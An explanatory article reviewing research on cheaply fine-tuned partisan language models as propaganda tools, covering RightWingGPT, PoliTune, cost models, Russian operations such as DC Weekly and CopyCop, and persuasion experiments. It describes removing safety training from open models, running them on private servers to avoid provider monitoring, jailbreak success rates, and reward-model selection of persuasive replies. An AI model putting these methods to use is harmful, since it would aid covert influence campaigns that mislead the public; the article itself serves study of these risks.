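# What disinformation research shows about cheaply tuned partisan models as propaganda tools

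## Partisan models and the 2023 forecast of automated propaganda

A partisan model is a language model trained to answer political questions consistently from one side. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from large collections of text to write by repeatedly predicting the next word. Since early 2023, researchers have shown more than once that a few hundred dollars of computing is enough to train an existing model to take a political side. Disinformation researchers, who study covert campaigns to sway opinion, want to know whether such a model would help propagandists by making text cheaper to produce, making it more persuasive, or spreading false claims to people who ask chatbots questions.

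### RightWingGPT

David Rozado, a researcher at Otago Polytechnic in New Zealand, announced RightWingGPT in February 2023. He had given ChatGPT 15 political orientation tests, and 14 of them classified its answers as left-leaning. Marginal Revolution's *RightWingGPT*, a blog post from the same month, quotes his aim of building a model with roughly the opposite leaning, whose answers would be socially conservative and would favour low taxes, a strong military, and giving up some civil liberties for protection from crime and terrorism.

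He did it by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small set of examples. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, describe building a model in two steps. Developers first train a neural network to predict the next word in an immense amount of raw text. Training gradually adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until its predictions resemble the actual text. A network can have hundreds of billions of parameters, and training a leading model in 2022 cost tens of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning is the optional and much cheaper second step, in which training continues on examples of the behaviour someone wants.

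Rozado's examples were questions paired with right-leaning answers. According to his announcement, reproduced in the forum thread *The Crazy Years*, he curated 354 answers to questions from 11 political orientation tests and 489 longer answers to political questions, partly from the views of writers such as Thomas Sowell and Roger Scruton. (His later brief for the Manhattan Institute, a US think tank, puts the number of longer answers at 224.) He then had another OpenAI model rephrase the material until he had 5,282 pairs. For each pair, such as a question about taxes with a conservative reply, training adjusted the model's parameters to make the words of that reply more likely. The base model, GPT-3 Davinci, already had grammar, general knowledge and the ability to construct an argument, which is why so few examples were enough.

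Trialling, training and testing RightWingGPT cost less than $300 in computing. That figure excludes the hours Rozado spent choosing answers and the cost of running the model for the public. He could not afford to run it publicly, so it stayed a private demonstration.

Rozado (2023) checked the result in *Danger in the Machine* by giving the model political tests it had not been trained on, because a model can repeat memorised answers without having acquired any general leaning. RightWingGPT consistently chose right-of-centre answers on the new tests too, and everyone he invited to talk with it agreed about its slant. In *The political preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) tuned a newer OpenAI model, gpt-3.5-turbo, both to the left and to the right. LeftWingGPT was trained on 34,434 snippets of text, including some from *The Atlantic* and *The New Yorker*, and a new RightWingGPT on 31,848, including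 some from *National Review*. Both scored on their intended side of the tests, and a third model, DepolarizingGPT, scored near the centre.

### Hosted and open models

Rozado made RightWingGPT by tuning Davinci, a hosted model, which ran on OpenAI's servers and which customers reached over the internet. He sent OpenAI the training examples, and the tuned model stayed with OpenAI. A provider of hosted models can monitor what customers do, restrict what they train and close their accounts, so OpenAI could have stopped RightWingGPT. Rozado reports no attempt to do so, and he used the same service for the later models.

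A hosted partisan model also depends on company decisions unrelated to politics. OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* set 4 January 2024 as the shutdown date for Davinci, and customers who wanted to keep a tuned version had to tune a replacement. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for tuned versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, the base of Rozado's 2024 models. The company closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026 and will stop accepting new jobs from its remaining customers on 6 January 2027. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* also forbid campaign messaging at scale and public-facing campaign chatbots, and violations can lead to account restrictions. The ban on campaigning covers advocacy for or against candidates, parties and ballot measures, so it might not apply to a bot that argued for low taxes in general.

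Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open model, and its developer cannot monitor or stop the use of downloaded copies. The clearest case of partisan tuning on open models is *PoliTune* (2024), a study by Agiza, Mostagir and Reda, whose team was led by Brown University. They shifted Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B to the right using posts from Truth Social, a platform with a conservative audience. They also shifted Llama3-8B to the left using posts from Democratic-leaning communities on Reddit.

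Raw posts made poor training material, so the researchers used a larger downloadable model, Llama3-70B, to remove posts that were irrelevant or off-message. This left 9,000 posts for the right and 11,000 for the left, and for each one the model wrote an instruction that the post could answer. In another version, the researchers replaced the posts with two new answers to each instruction, also written by Llama3-70B, one from the wanted side and one from the opposite side. Training on such pairs, a method known as direct preference optimization, raises the probability of the wanted answer relative to the unwanted one. Sets of 2,800 pairs for the right and 2,300 for the left were enough to shift the models.

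The team kept the cost down with a technique called low-rank adaptation. Much of a language model's computation consists of multiplying its input by large grids of numbers. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every number in such a grid, *W*. Low-rank adaptation leaves *W* unchanged and trains two thin grids, *B* and *A*, so that the model uses *W* + *sBA*, where *s* is a fixed scaling factor. A 4,096-by-4,096 grid holds about 16.8 million numbers. If the thin grids are 16 numbers wide, as in *PoliTune*, *B* and *A* together hold about 131,000, less than one per cent of that.

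All of this ran on a single data-centre graphics processor. (In Brown University's *Researchers show how AI tools can be tuned*, the engineering professor Sherief Reda puts the effort at about a day on a laptop.) The training used only downloadable models, so neither the team nor a propagandist would have had to go through a provider to build a working partisan model. The team needed a hosted model, GPT-4, only to score the tuned models' answers from 0 for strongly left to 20 for strongly right.

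### The forecast of January 2023

Goldstein and colleagues published their forecast a few weeks before RightWingGPT appeared. It came out of a year-long collaboration between OpenAI, the Stanford Internet Observatory and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In October 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, they gathered 30 experts on disinformation, machine learning and policy for a two-day workshop. The conclusions are their own rather than a consensus of the participants, and they call the exercise "inherently speculative".

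The 2023 forecast defines an influence operation as a covert or deceptive effort to influence the opinions of a target audience, and propaganda as information designed to shape perceptions in order to further an actor's interest. A message can meet either definition whether or not it is true. Rozado announced RightWingGPT under that name, so it was neither covert nor deceptive and was not an influence operation. Using the same model to write as two hundred invented voters in Ohio would be part of one, even if every sentence were accurate.

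The 2023 forecast organized its predictions using a scheme by the disinformation researcher Camille François, which separates the actors behind a campaign, their behaviour, and the content they spread. On actors, it predicted that cheaper text would draw in more propagandists and favour firms that run campaigns for hire. It gave the example of GPT-4chan, an early relative of the partisan models. In 2022, a researcher made GPT-4chan by fine-tuning a downloadable model on posts from the message board 4chan, then had it put more than 30,000 posts on the board in three days. On behaviour, the forecast predicted larger campaigns, cheaper testing of messages across platforms, and new tactics such as chatbots that try to persuade people one at a time.

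The predictions about content are the most relevant to tuning. Investigators often catch an operation because its accounts paste identical text, or because a supposed local misuses an idiom. A model can word the same message differently each time and supply idioms that a foreign operator doesn't know. In *PoliTune*, Agiza and colleagues treat the short, lower-case replies of their models trained on users' own posts as a defect. Such replies are a defect in an essay but might be an advantage for an account posing as an ordinary forum user, although the study did not test this.

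Goldstein and colleagues also list four things a propagandist needs:

1. a model capable of producing realistic text;
2. reliable access to it;
3. the means to distribute what it writes;
4. an audience that the text can influence.

They use the list mainly to sort possible countermeasures, including limits on model access, but it also shows how far fine-tuning gets a propagandist. Fine-tuning makes a model better at a particular task, and an open model provides access. A propagandist with both still needs accounts that platforms won't remove and readers inclined to believe what they post. Rozado spent $300 on his model and could use it only as long as OpenAI allowed.

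Goldstein and colleagues judged that fine-tuning public models "might not be within the reach of most individuals" but was likely feasible for any state and for many firms and wealthy people. They were referring to downloadable models, for which users have to find their own hardware and expertise, though they noted that some providers sold fine-tuning as a service. RightWingGPT was cheap enough to nearly refute their judgment on price, but it is not a direct test because OpenAI supplied Rozado with both the hardware and the expertise. *PoliTune* is a better test because it used downloadable models throughout. By 2024, one processor and publicly available software were enough, so money was no longer much of a barrier, though the work still took some skill.

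One of the "critical unknowns" that Goldstein and colleagues set out is whether models engineered for influence operations would be more effective than generic ones. They suggested that a propagandist might tune a small, weak model for one job for less than it costs to build a large general one, or might tune a leading model and gain abilities that nobody had before. The researchers imagined training a model on signals such as click-through data to make it better at influencing people, and noted that advertising firms had commercial reasons to develop the method first. However, there was already some evidence that GPT-3 could write slanted news articles when prompted, with no special training, so tuning would need some other benefit to justify its expense. The advantage of prompting seemed to shrink as tasks got harder. Generic models of the time were better at writing a few conservative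 tweets than at rewriting a news story so that it subtly favoured a conservative line.

### Slant, compliance and persuasive power

"Adapted for influence" can mean several things, and success at one is not evidence of success at another. Someone who tunes a model may want it to have a political slant, so that it takes one side without being reminded to. They may want it to comply with requests that a standard model would refuse. Or they may want its text to change readers' minds more than it otherwise would.

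Rozado and the Brown team used questionnaires, which can measure slant but not how convincing an answer is. *PoliTune* reports how two tuned versions of Llama3-8B responded to the claim that controlling inflation matters more than controlling unemployment. Both responses expressed strong agreement. The version trained on users' posts added only that unemployment is a sign of a bad economy, which if anything supports the opposite view. The version trained on paired answers added a paragraph about wages, living costs and purchasing power. A political test would record the same answer from both, though a reader would hardly find them equally convincing.

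Models not tuned for politics vary considerably in how readily they comply. When Rozado tested 24 chatbots, GPT-4 gave no usable answer 33 per cent of the time, mostly because it claimed to have no political preferences. For one model built on the open Mistral-7B, the figure was under one per cent. Declining to give an opinion is a mild refusal, and a model that does so may still write a partisan leaflet on request. But for a propagandist whose requests are refused, removing the refusals could be more useful than any built-in slant, because a compliant model will argue whichever side it is told to. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), training on conspiracy material overrode a model's remaining refusals in a separate step, before any training in persuasion began.

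Persuasive power is the hardest of these to establish because it requires testing with people. The usual measure is the persuasive effect, the difference in average opinion, in percentage points, between people who received a message and a control group who did not. Neither Rozado nor the Brown team ran such a comparison. Rozado worried instead that people would turn to chatbots that already agreed with them and grow further apart, which could happen without anyone changing their mind. In Brown University's October 2024 account of *PoliTune*, Reda says the team's next step is to have people talk with the left- and right-leaning models to see whether the models could change their views.

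## What propaganda costs with a tuned model, and who produces it that way

Tuning a model can be worthwhile even if it doesn't make the text more persuasive, because a propagandist who wants volume mainly needs usable posts at a low price. Goldstein and colleagues included a short calculation of when a model is cheaper than paid writers. One of them, Musser, later greatly extended it in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023), adding wages and workloads from real Russian operations.

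### The price of a usable post

The calculation uses five quantities:

- *w*, the hourly wage of the people working on the campaign;
- *Lh*, the number of posts a person can write in an hour;
- *Lr*, the number of machine-written posts a person can review in an hour;
- *c*, the cost of generating one post with the model;
- *p*, the share of the model's posts that are good enough to use.

A post written by hand costs *w*/*Lh*. With a model, each draft costs *c* to generate and *w*/*Lr* to review. The reviewer reads 1/*p* drafts on average to find a usable one, so a usable post costs (*c* + *w*/*Lr*)/*p*.

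The cost of generating a short post, *c*, is tiny compared with the reviewer's pay. If *c* is set to zero, the wage cancels out and the model is cheaper whenever *Lr*/*Lh* > 1/*p*. This means that reviewing must be faster than writing by a factor larger than the number of drafts needed, on average, to get one good post. Goldstein and colleagues give the example of a model whose drafts are usable just over 20 per cent of the time. Such a model saves money if a person can read five posts in the time it takes to write one.

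Suppose, for illustration, that a campaign pays staff $20 an hour each, and one person can write 10 posts or review 100 in that time. Suppose also that a model generates each draft for a tenth of a cent. A post written by hand then costs $2, and a reviewed draft costs 20.1 cents.

| Share of drafts usable (*p*) | Cost of a usable post |
|---|---|
| 5% | $4.02 |
| 10% | $2.01 |
| 25% | $0.80 |
| 50% | $0.40 |

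At 5 per cent the model costs twice as much as a writer, because the reviewer reads 19 useless drafts for every good one.

Tuning would save money by raising *p*, the share of posts that are usable. If $300 of tuning, about what RightWingGPT cost, raised that share from 25 to 50 per cent, each usable post would cost 40 cents less and the tuning would pay for itself after about 750 posts. The Gradient reported that GPT-4chan, a model tuned on message-board posts in 2022, made 15,000 posts in 24 hours. At that rate, 750 posts would take a little over an hour.

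Tuning saves much less if most of the untuned model's posts are already usable. Raising the usable share from 85 to 95 per cent would save only about 2.5 cents a post, so it would take about 12,000 posts to recover the same $300. Neither Rozado nor the *PoliTune* team measured how many of their models' answers a propagandist could use, so it is unclear whether partisan tuning raises *p* at all.

Real propagandists also earn much less than $20 an hour. Musser used job advertisements and press reports, mostly about the Internet Research Agency in St Petersburg, to estimate wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and an output of 5 to 25 posts an hour. On these estimates, a post written by hand costs an average of 44 cents. Musser assumed that reviewing is 2 to 10 times faster than writing, based on studies of programmers using AI, and ran the calculation with 10,000 random combinations of these values.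 On average, a model became worthwhile once 25 per cent of its drafts were usable, with a 95 per cent interval of 12 to 51 per cent. If 75 per cent were usable, a campaign of ten million posts would save about $3 million (interval $430,000 to $9.4 million), or roughly two-thirds of its writing costs. With values from the middle of Musser's ranges, the $300 spent on tuning in the illustration would take about 2,000 posts to recover instead of 750.

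### Doing without the reviewer

Most of the remaining cost is the reviewer's wage, so the obvious way to save more is to have a model do the reviewing. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (Olejnik, 2025) tested whether small models on ordinary hardware could both write and grade political posts. Four models played eight personas, from far left to far right, in 180 threads from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. For each persona, a model replied once to the opening post and once to the comment the poster had picked as the best counter-argument.

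The models produced 11,520 replies and refused none. One of the four models also scored how well each reply matched its persona's style, tone and politics, and median scores were between 4.1 and 4.3 out of 5. The far-left and far-right personas were more extreme when answering an opponent. Depending on the model, 42 to 64 per cent of their replies to opening posts counted as extreme, compared with 69 to 85 per cent of their replies to counter-arguments. The choice of persona affected the results more than the choice of model.

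Olejnik created the personas with written instructions and no tuning, so even small models may not need tuning to hold a partisan line in short replies. But a reply can stay in character and still be unusable. When answering opening posts, the models came within 20 per cent of the requested length at most a quarter of the time. No person read the replies, and a model that grades text from its own family may miss faults that a person would notice.

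If automatic review worked well enough, it would weaken the financial case for tuning. Suppose generating a draft and having a second model review it each cost a tenth of a cent. If 25 per cent of drafts were usable, each usable post would cost 0.8 cents. Tuning that doubled that share would save 0.4 cents a post, so $300 of tuning would pay for itself only after 75,000 usable posts.

### Renting a model or tuning one

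Propagandists who tune an open model also avoid monitoring by a provider. Musser compared a hosted model with an open one tuned for $600 to match it, with 85 per cent of drafts from each usable. In this scenario, the hosted model's provider detects misuse once in every 1,000 outputs, and a worker then spends between half an hour and two hours getting started again. Each detection costs the propagandist $6.84 on average, or less than a cent per output. Tuning is therefore cheaper only for large campaigns, those with more than about 130,000 outputs (interval 38,000 to 420,000).

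Open models also limit how much monitoring can raise a propagandist's costs. If the only alternative were human writers, ideal monitoring could raise the cost of a ten-million-post campaign by up to about $3.5 million. If the propagandist could switch to an open model that performed 90 per cent as well, monitoring could add less than $250,000. Musser saw little reason for even a state to train its own model from scratch. Training would cost $4.6 million, compared with $600 for tuning an existing model, and would be cheaper overall only after about 410 million outputs.

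### From copied articles to a private server

The best record of how AI changed a real operation comes from DC Weekly, a Russian influence operation's website that posed as an American news outlet. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) analysed the 22,889 articles it published between April and November 2023 in *Generative propaganda*. Until 20 September, its operators copied articles, largely from The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state outlet RT, and replaced mentions of the source with the site's own name. After that date, they used OpenAI's GPT-3, a hosted model, to rewrite stories, mostly from Fox News and Russian state media.

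After the switch, the site's daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The researchers left the two months before the switch out of the comparison because the site had slowed down then. The new articles also covered a wider range of topics, and 880 Americans in a survey experiment found them about as credible and persuasive as the old ones. Wack and colleagues could not rule out that the operators had changed other things at the same time, such as their staffing.

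DC Weekly doesn't fit the cost formula well, because its operators had been copying articles almost for free, so the model wasn't replacing paid writers. They gained original wording and a wider choice of sources, since they could now take a story from a mainstream outlet and prompt a general-purpose model to add the slant. Some articles went online with the model's notes still attached, including a note that the text favoured Republicans and Trump and showed Democrats and Biden in a negative light.

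After the BBC exposed DC Weekly in December 2023, sites that worked the same way appeared under the names of other American cities. The security company Recorded Future calls the network behind these sites CopyCop and links it to John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow. Recorded Future's September 2025 report, *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets*, counts more than 300 new sites that year. The company judged that the network had probably stopped relying on Western AI providers and was running its own copies of Llama 3, Meta's open model, with the safety training removed.

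Recorded Future connects the network to the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation. According to the U.S. Treasury's press release *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia*, the Center built its own AI server because foreign hosting services would have blocked its activity. The GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, helped pay for the server, the rent on the apartment that housed it, and at least 100 websites.

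CopyCop is also the closest known case of a real operation attempting partisan tuning. At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan complained that there were no very good models for amplifying Russian news. He said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to tune Western models on Russian narratives. It is unclear whether he ever tuned one. Recorded Future thinks CopyCop most likely uses publicly available models that other people had modified to refuse less, so the pro-Russian slant may still come from prompts, as it did at DC Weekly.

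Using a private server may have lowered the quality of the network's articles. Recorded Future notes that removing safety training can make a model worse at following instructions, and CopyCop has published articles containing stray remarks from the model, including one about its knowledge cutoff. However, DC Weekly made the same kind of mistake with a hosted OpenAI model, so careless review probably explains some of these errors. An operation that publishes drafts unread spends effectively nothing on review.

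### What exposure costs

Propagandists also still use hosted models. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts, very likely run from Russia, that the company had banned. The accounts promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel whose "sovereignty index" cast Russia in a favourable light. The operators had ChatGPT write posts and comments for five platforms and told it to hide any sign that the authors were Russian. Of the 36 institute articles that OpenAI checked, 34 were copied from work published elsewhere and so required no model.

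OpenAI's investigators started from the generated posts and traced them to the institute's website and about a dozen Telegram channels. Musser's $6.84 covers only the time needed to resume work after a ban. Here the provider exposed the whole operation, which must have cost its operators far more, so propagandists have a stronger reason to use an open model than the cost formula implies. Olejnik argued that covert operators can't rely on other companies' servers for this reason, yet the Burke operators did. Musser had allowed for this, noting that propagandists may choose the tool that is easiest to adopt even when another would be cheaper.

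### Controls that stop working after a download

Account bans, usage monitoring, country restrictions and shutdown dates work only while requests pass through the provider's servers, so none of them affects a downloaded copy. The developer can still forbid certain uses in the licence, but a propagandist can easily ignore those terms, as *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) notes. Users can also train away the model's refusals.

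GPT-4chan shows how little a late intervention achieves. Its creator, Yannic Kilcher, put the model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. By the time the head of Hugging Face cut off access, people had downloaded it more than 1,000 times (Fortune, 2022). Developers have somewhat more influence over users who run open models through specialised hosting companies, because those companies know which models they are running and could cooperate on monitoring. A private server like the one in the Treasury's account avoids that monitoring too.

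Social media platforms can still act because they can see the accounts, whichever model wrote the text. Users concluded that GPT-4chan was a bot from how often it posted throughout the board.

### Whether text was holding propagandists back

Even if all of this is true, open models may not make propaganda much worse. Kapoor and colleagues argue that open models should be judged by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add to what people can already do with closed models or older technology. To establish it, a study has to describe the threat, the existing risk and the existing defences, give evidence of added risk, consider how easily society could adapt, and state its assumptions. They checked seven studies of different kinds of misuse against this list and found six incomplete, including Musser's. Musser's study may well be right about costs, but it does not by itself show that open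 models increase the harm from disinformation. Musser acknowledged part of the problem, noting that maintaining a large network of fake accounts often costs more than writing the posts.

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, go further and argue that fears about AI and misinformation are overblown. Misinformation is already plentiful and free, yet the average internet user sees very little of it. A small, vocal group, often strong partisans or people with little trust in institutions, seeks it out and consumes most of it. Producing more does not make people want more, and their attention is limited. On this view, the main constraint on propaganda is the cost of reaching people, which a language model does little to reduce.

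The Burke campaign fits this argument well. It had plenty of free text, and its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, but its typical posts drew few views. CopyCop fits only partly. Of 35 American-themed sites that Recorded Future identified in April 2025, 29 had only republished news from elsewhere. The stories that spread were fabrications, such as fake whistleblower interviews, that sympathetic influencers promoted, and they regularly drew high engagement. That supports the claim that distribution matters more than the volume of text. It is less reassuring about demand, because the network found an audience once it had people to spread its stories.

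The demand argument has other limits. Simon and colleagues rely mostly on evidence from wealthy democracies and say the effects could be larger elsewhere. Their reasoning also applies better to articles, which compete for readers, than to short comments meant to make an opinion look popular. Such comments depend on quantity, though each invented speaker still needs an account. Some propaganda sites may also matter more as sources for chatbots than for their human readers.

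If open models added a great deal of risk, hosted models should be much harder to misuse. *Beyond Spam Bots* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia, 2026), from NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, compares the two. The researchers sent eight models prompts designed to elicit forbidden content, such as hate speech or material on weapons and self-harm, and counted how often the prompts succeeded.

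| Model | Misinformation | Harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 5.75% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 17% | 0.25% |
| Grok-4-Fast | 34.25% | 3.75% |
| Mistral-Medium | 47.25% | 11.78% |
| Qwen3-235B | 60.75% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.25% | 3.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.25% | 30.5% |
| Open model with safety training removed | 80% | 74.5% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a hosted model, produced misinformation almost as often as the modified open one, but the two were 71 points apart on harmful content. Removing a model's safety training therefore seems to matter much less for propaganda than for, say, advice on weapons. A propagandist can choose the most compliant hosted model, so comparing the modified model with Claude-4-Sonnet overstates the risk it adds. There are even fewer obstacles to generating partisan argument that contains no falsehoods, since Olejnik's models never refused.

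Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia did not compare the modified model with the unmodified original, so its 80 per cent result can't be attributed to the modification alone. They also measured only whether a model produced the text. The provider of a hosted model can still notice the misuse afterwards and close the account, as OpenAI did with the Burke operators, but no company can cut off a copy of Llama 3 running on a propagandist's own server.

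## Whether targeting or tuning makes a model more persuasive

A propagandist with a private model can generate as much text as they want, but the text is of little use if it doesn't change readers' minds. Researchers have tried to make models more persuasive by giving them information about the reader and by training them on messages that worked. The training experiments bear on whether models engineered for influence would outperform generic ones, a question Goldstein and colleagues left open in 2023.

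### Messages written for one reader

Microtargeting means tailoring a political message to the recorded traits of its recipient. It became notorious after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica used data from 50 million Facebook users to target advertisements in the 2016 US presidential election. Writing a separate message for every voter used to be impractical, but a language model can write each one in seconds.

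Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tested whether tailoring messages to individual readers makes them more persuasive. They recruited 8,587 Americans through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Participants reported ten traits, including age, religion, occupation and party. Most then read a message of about 200 words that GPT-4 had just written in support of a position on one of four issues. Some messages used no personal information, some used one to nine of the reader's real traits, and some used traits the reader did not have, to check whether any effect of tailoring depended on the traits being correct. A control group read nothing. The table gives the persuasive effects in percentage points.

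| Issue | Untargeted | Correct traits | Wrong traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| China sanctions | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| NATO support | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

On average, correctly targeted messages did not differ significantly in persuasiveness from untargeted ones (P = 0.226) or wrongly targeted ones (P = 0.152). The P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if there were no true difference. On China sanctions and NATO, correctly targeted messages were significantly less persuasive than untargeted ones. Almost none of the messages were persuasive on renewable energy, which most participants already supported.

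More information about the reader did not help much either. Each added trait changed the effect by 0.13 points (P = 0.20), so even at face value, going from one trait to nine would add only about a point. No single trait was more useful than the others.

Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best arguments may be those that appeal to nearly everyone. Alternatively, GPT-4 may represent particular groups' beliefs inaccurately, or rely on stereotypes that put readers off.

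### What the null result leaves open

Correct targeting and no targeting did not differ significantly, but a small benefit from targeting is still possible. The 95 per cent interval for the average difference, calculated from the P value, runs from targeting being roughly 3.6 points worse to 0.9 points better, which makes a large benefit unlikely.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, reached a similar result with GPT-4 in two American experiments, one on immigration (1,862 people) and one on schools (1,819). A generic message, a microtargeted message and a six-turn conversation in which the model argued its case each moved opinion by about 2.5 to 4 points. The experiments could not reliably detect differences between these approaches smaller than about 1.5 to 2 points, so they could also have missed a small benefit.

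Other researchers did find an advantage for targeting. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, measured British participants' openness to experience, a personality trait, and showed them political advertisements. People rated advertisements as more persuasive when the style matched their level of openness. This held for real Facebook advertisements and, more weakly, for versions that ChatGPT had rewritten to suit people high or low in openness. The effect narrowly missed statistical significance for versions rewritten by the older GPT-3. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, also found that personalized ChatGPT messages had more influence than generic ones, across four studies with 1,788 people.

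Simchon and colleagues asked people how persuasive an advertisement was but did not measure whether it changed their opinions. They defend this measure with a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.41 between such ratings and attitudes or intentions. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) cites other research in which ratings rarely matched actual effects. A moderate correlation across many messages is weak evidence about a small difference between two versions of one advertisement, so the result from Hackenburg and Margetts deserves more weight on whether targeting changes minds.

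Teeny and Matz objected to that result in a published letter, arguing that GPT-4 had not personalized the messages enough and that basic demographic facts were a poor substitute for psychological traits. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts accepted that the personalization was slight. Readers of correctly targeted messages were only 4.3 points more likely than readers of generic ones to say the message would appeal to someone "somewhat similar" to them. But they found the objection about traits puzzling, because party, age and race strongly shape political attitudes and are the facts that campaigns actually have. Personality data are harder to get, though Simchon and colleagues point to research that inferred personality from Facebook likes.

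*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* is often cited for a much larger figure from live debates, an 81.2 per cent increase in the odds of persuasion through personalization. According to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, however, this figure compares GPT-4 with personal data to human debaters without any, so it also includes any advantage GPT-4 had over people even without the data.

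### Choosing replies with a reward model

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) provides the best estimate of what targeting adds. Its experiments involved 76,977 people in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. Conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. The researchers personalized them in three ways: putting the participant's views in the prompt, fine-tuning on personalized conversations, and using personal data to choose between replies. Overall, personalization added 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point. The 2024 experiment could have missed an effect that small.

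Other changes mattered more. Conversations with GPT-4o were 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. This advantage did not appear in the Argyle experiments, which used an older model and only two topics. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence made it 2.29 points more persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive.

The team also tried to make the open model Llama 3.1 more persuasive. It fine-tuned the 8-billion and 405-billion parameter versions to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. This increased persuasion by 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant (P = 0.230).

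Selecting replies with a reward model was far more effective. At every turn, Llama drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model scored each by how far it was predicted to move the participant's opinion, given the conversation so far. The participant saw only the reply with the highest score. This added 2.32 points across the two sizes of Llama. It took the 8-billion-parameter version from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o at 8.6. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o still did better, at 11.8.

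Hosted models gained only about 0.6 points from the same procedure. The researchers suspect this is because these models' drafts are more alike, so the reward model has less variety to choose from.

In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg says the results show that very small, widely available models can be fine-tuned to match huge proprietary ones. This is easy to misread, because fine-tuning the small model achieved almost nothing, and choosing between its replies did not change its parameters. The model that learned to recognize persuasive replies was a tuned copy of GPT-4o, which ran on OpenAI's servers.

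A propagandist copying this method would therefore depend on a provider again, since OpenAI runs the tuning service and has since closed it to new customers. An open model might be able to do the scoring, but the team did not report testing one. The method also needs evidence of what changes people's minds. The team trained the reward model on 56,283 conversations with people whose opinions the researchers had measured before and after. At the roughly $2.39 per conversation that Chen and colleagues estimate for Prolific, the data alone would cost about $135,000. RightWingGPT's training examples needed no such measurements, which is partly why it was so cheap.

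### Persuasion and accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues also used a version of GPT-4o with web search to check 466,769 claims the models made. Its accuracy scores correlated closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages (r = 0.84). It rated 81 per cent of the claims as accurate overall, but the settings that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When told to focus on facts and evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. Reward-model selection lowered Llama's accuracy by 2.2 points. Plain fine-tuning, which did not make Llama significantly more persuasive, raised its accuracy by 4.9 points.

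Models that made more checkable claims were more persuasive, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points of additional persuasion. A model that makes more claims in a conversation may simply get more of them wrong. In the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, the effect reached 15.9 points, and 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average. The falsehoods themselves do not seem to persuade people, because when the researchers told the largest Llama model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

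This means a propagandist could use a partisan model effectively by having it present only true facts that favour one side, and fact-checkers would have little to object to.

### When fine-tuning did help

An experiment from October 2026 appears to contradict the finding that plain fine-tuning adds nothing. In *Successive Training Stages*, Dalmiere and colleagues took an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 that they had already trained on conspiracy material and trained it further on persuasive text. They gave a third version an extra stage of training, which taught it to prefer stronger arguments over weaker ones. A total of 835 Americans read personalized messages on ten issues from one of these three versions or from GPT-4, while a control group read neutral text. The model trained on persuasive text moved opinion 0.30 standard deviations more than the one trained only on conspiracy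 material. The extra stage added almost nothing.

Much of the conflict may come from the teams' different baselines. Hackenburg's team started from a model that could already hold an ordinary conversation and had instructions to persuade. Dalmiere's team started from one that had been trained to imitate conspiracy websites, which may well have made it worse at arguing about topics such as whether to keep the penny. Persuasive training might have restored an ability that the conspiracy training had damaged. Dalmiere's study did not include the model as it was before either stage, so it can't show whether persuasive training made the model better than it was originally.

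The formats also differed. Dalmiere's participants read finished texts, which a model could make much more persuasive by learning to write well-built arguments. In a conversation, a model also has to answer objections, and imitating old transcripts may not make it better at that.

The 0.30 figure comes from a comparison involving 339 people, which gives an approximate interval of 0.1 to 0.5 standard deviations, while Hackenburg's training experiment had 27,605 participants across all its conditions. Dalmiere and colleagues did not preregister their study. They found that GPT-4 did no better than neutral text, but GPT-4 moved opinion by several points in both the Argyle experiments and the 2024 microtargeting study. Something about the materials or the procedure probably weakened GPT-4's messages, so the small model's lead over it is not good evidence that tuning beats a stronger model.

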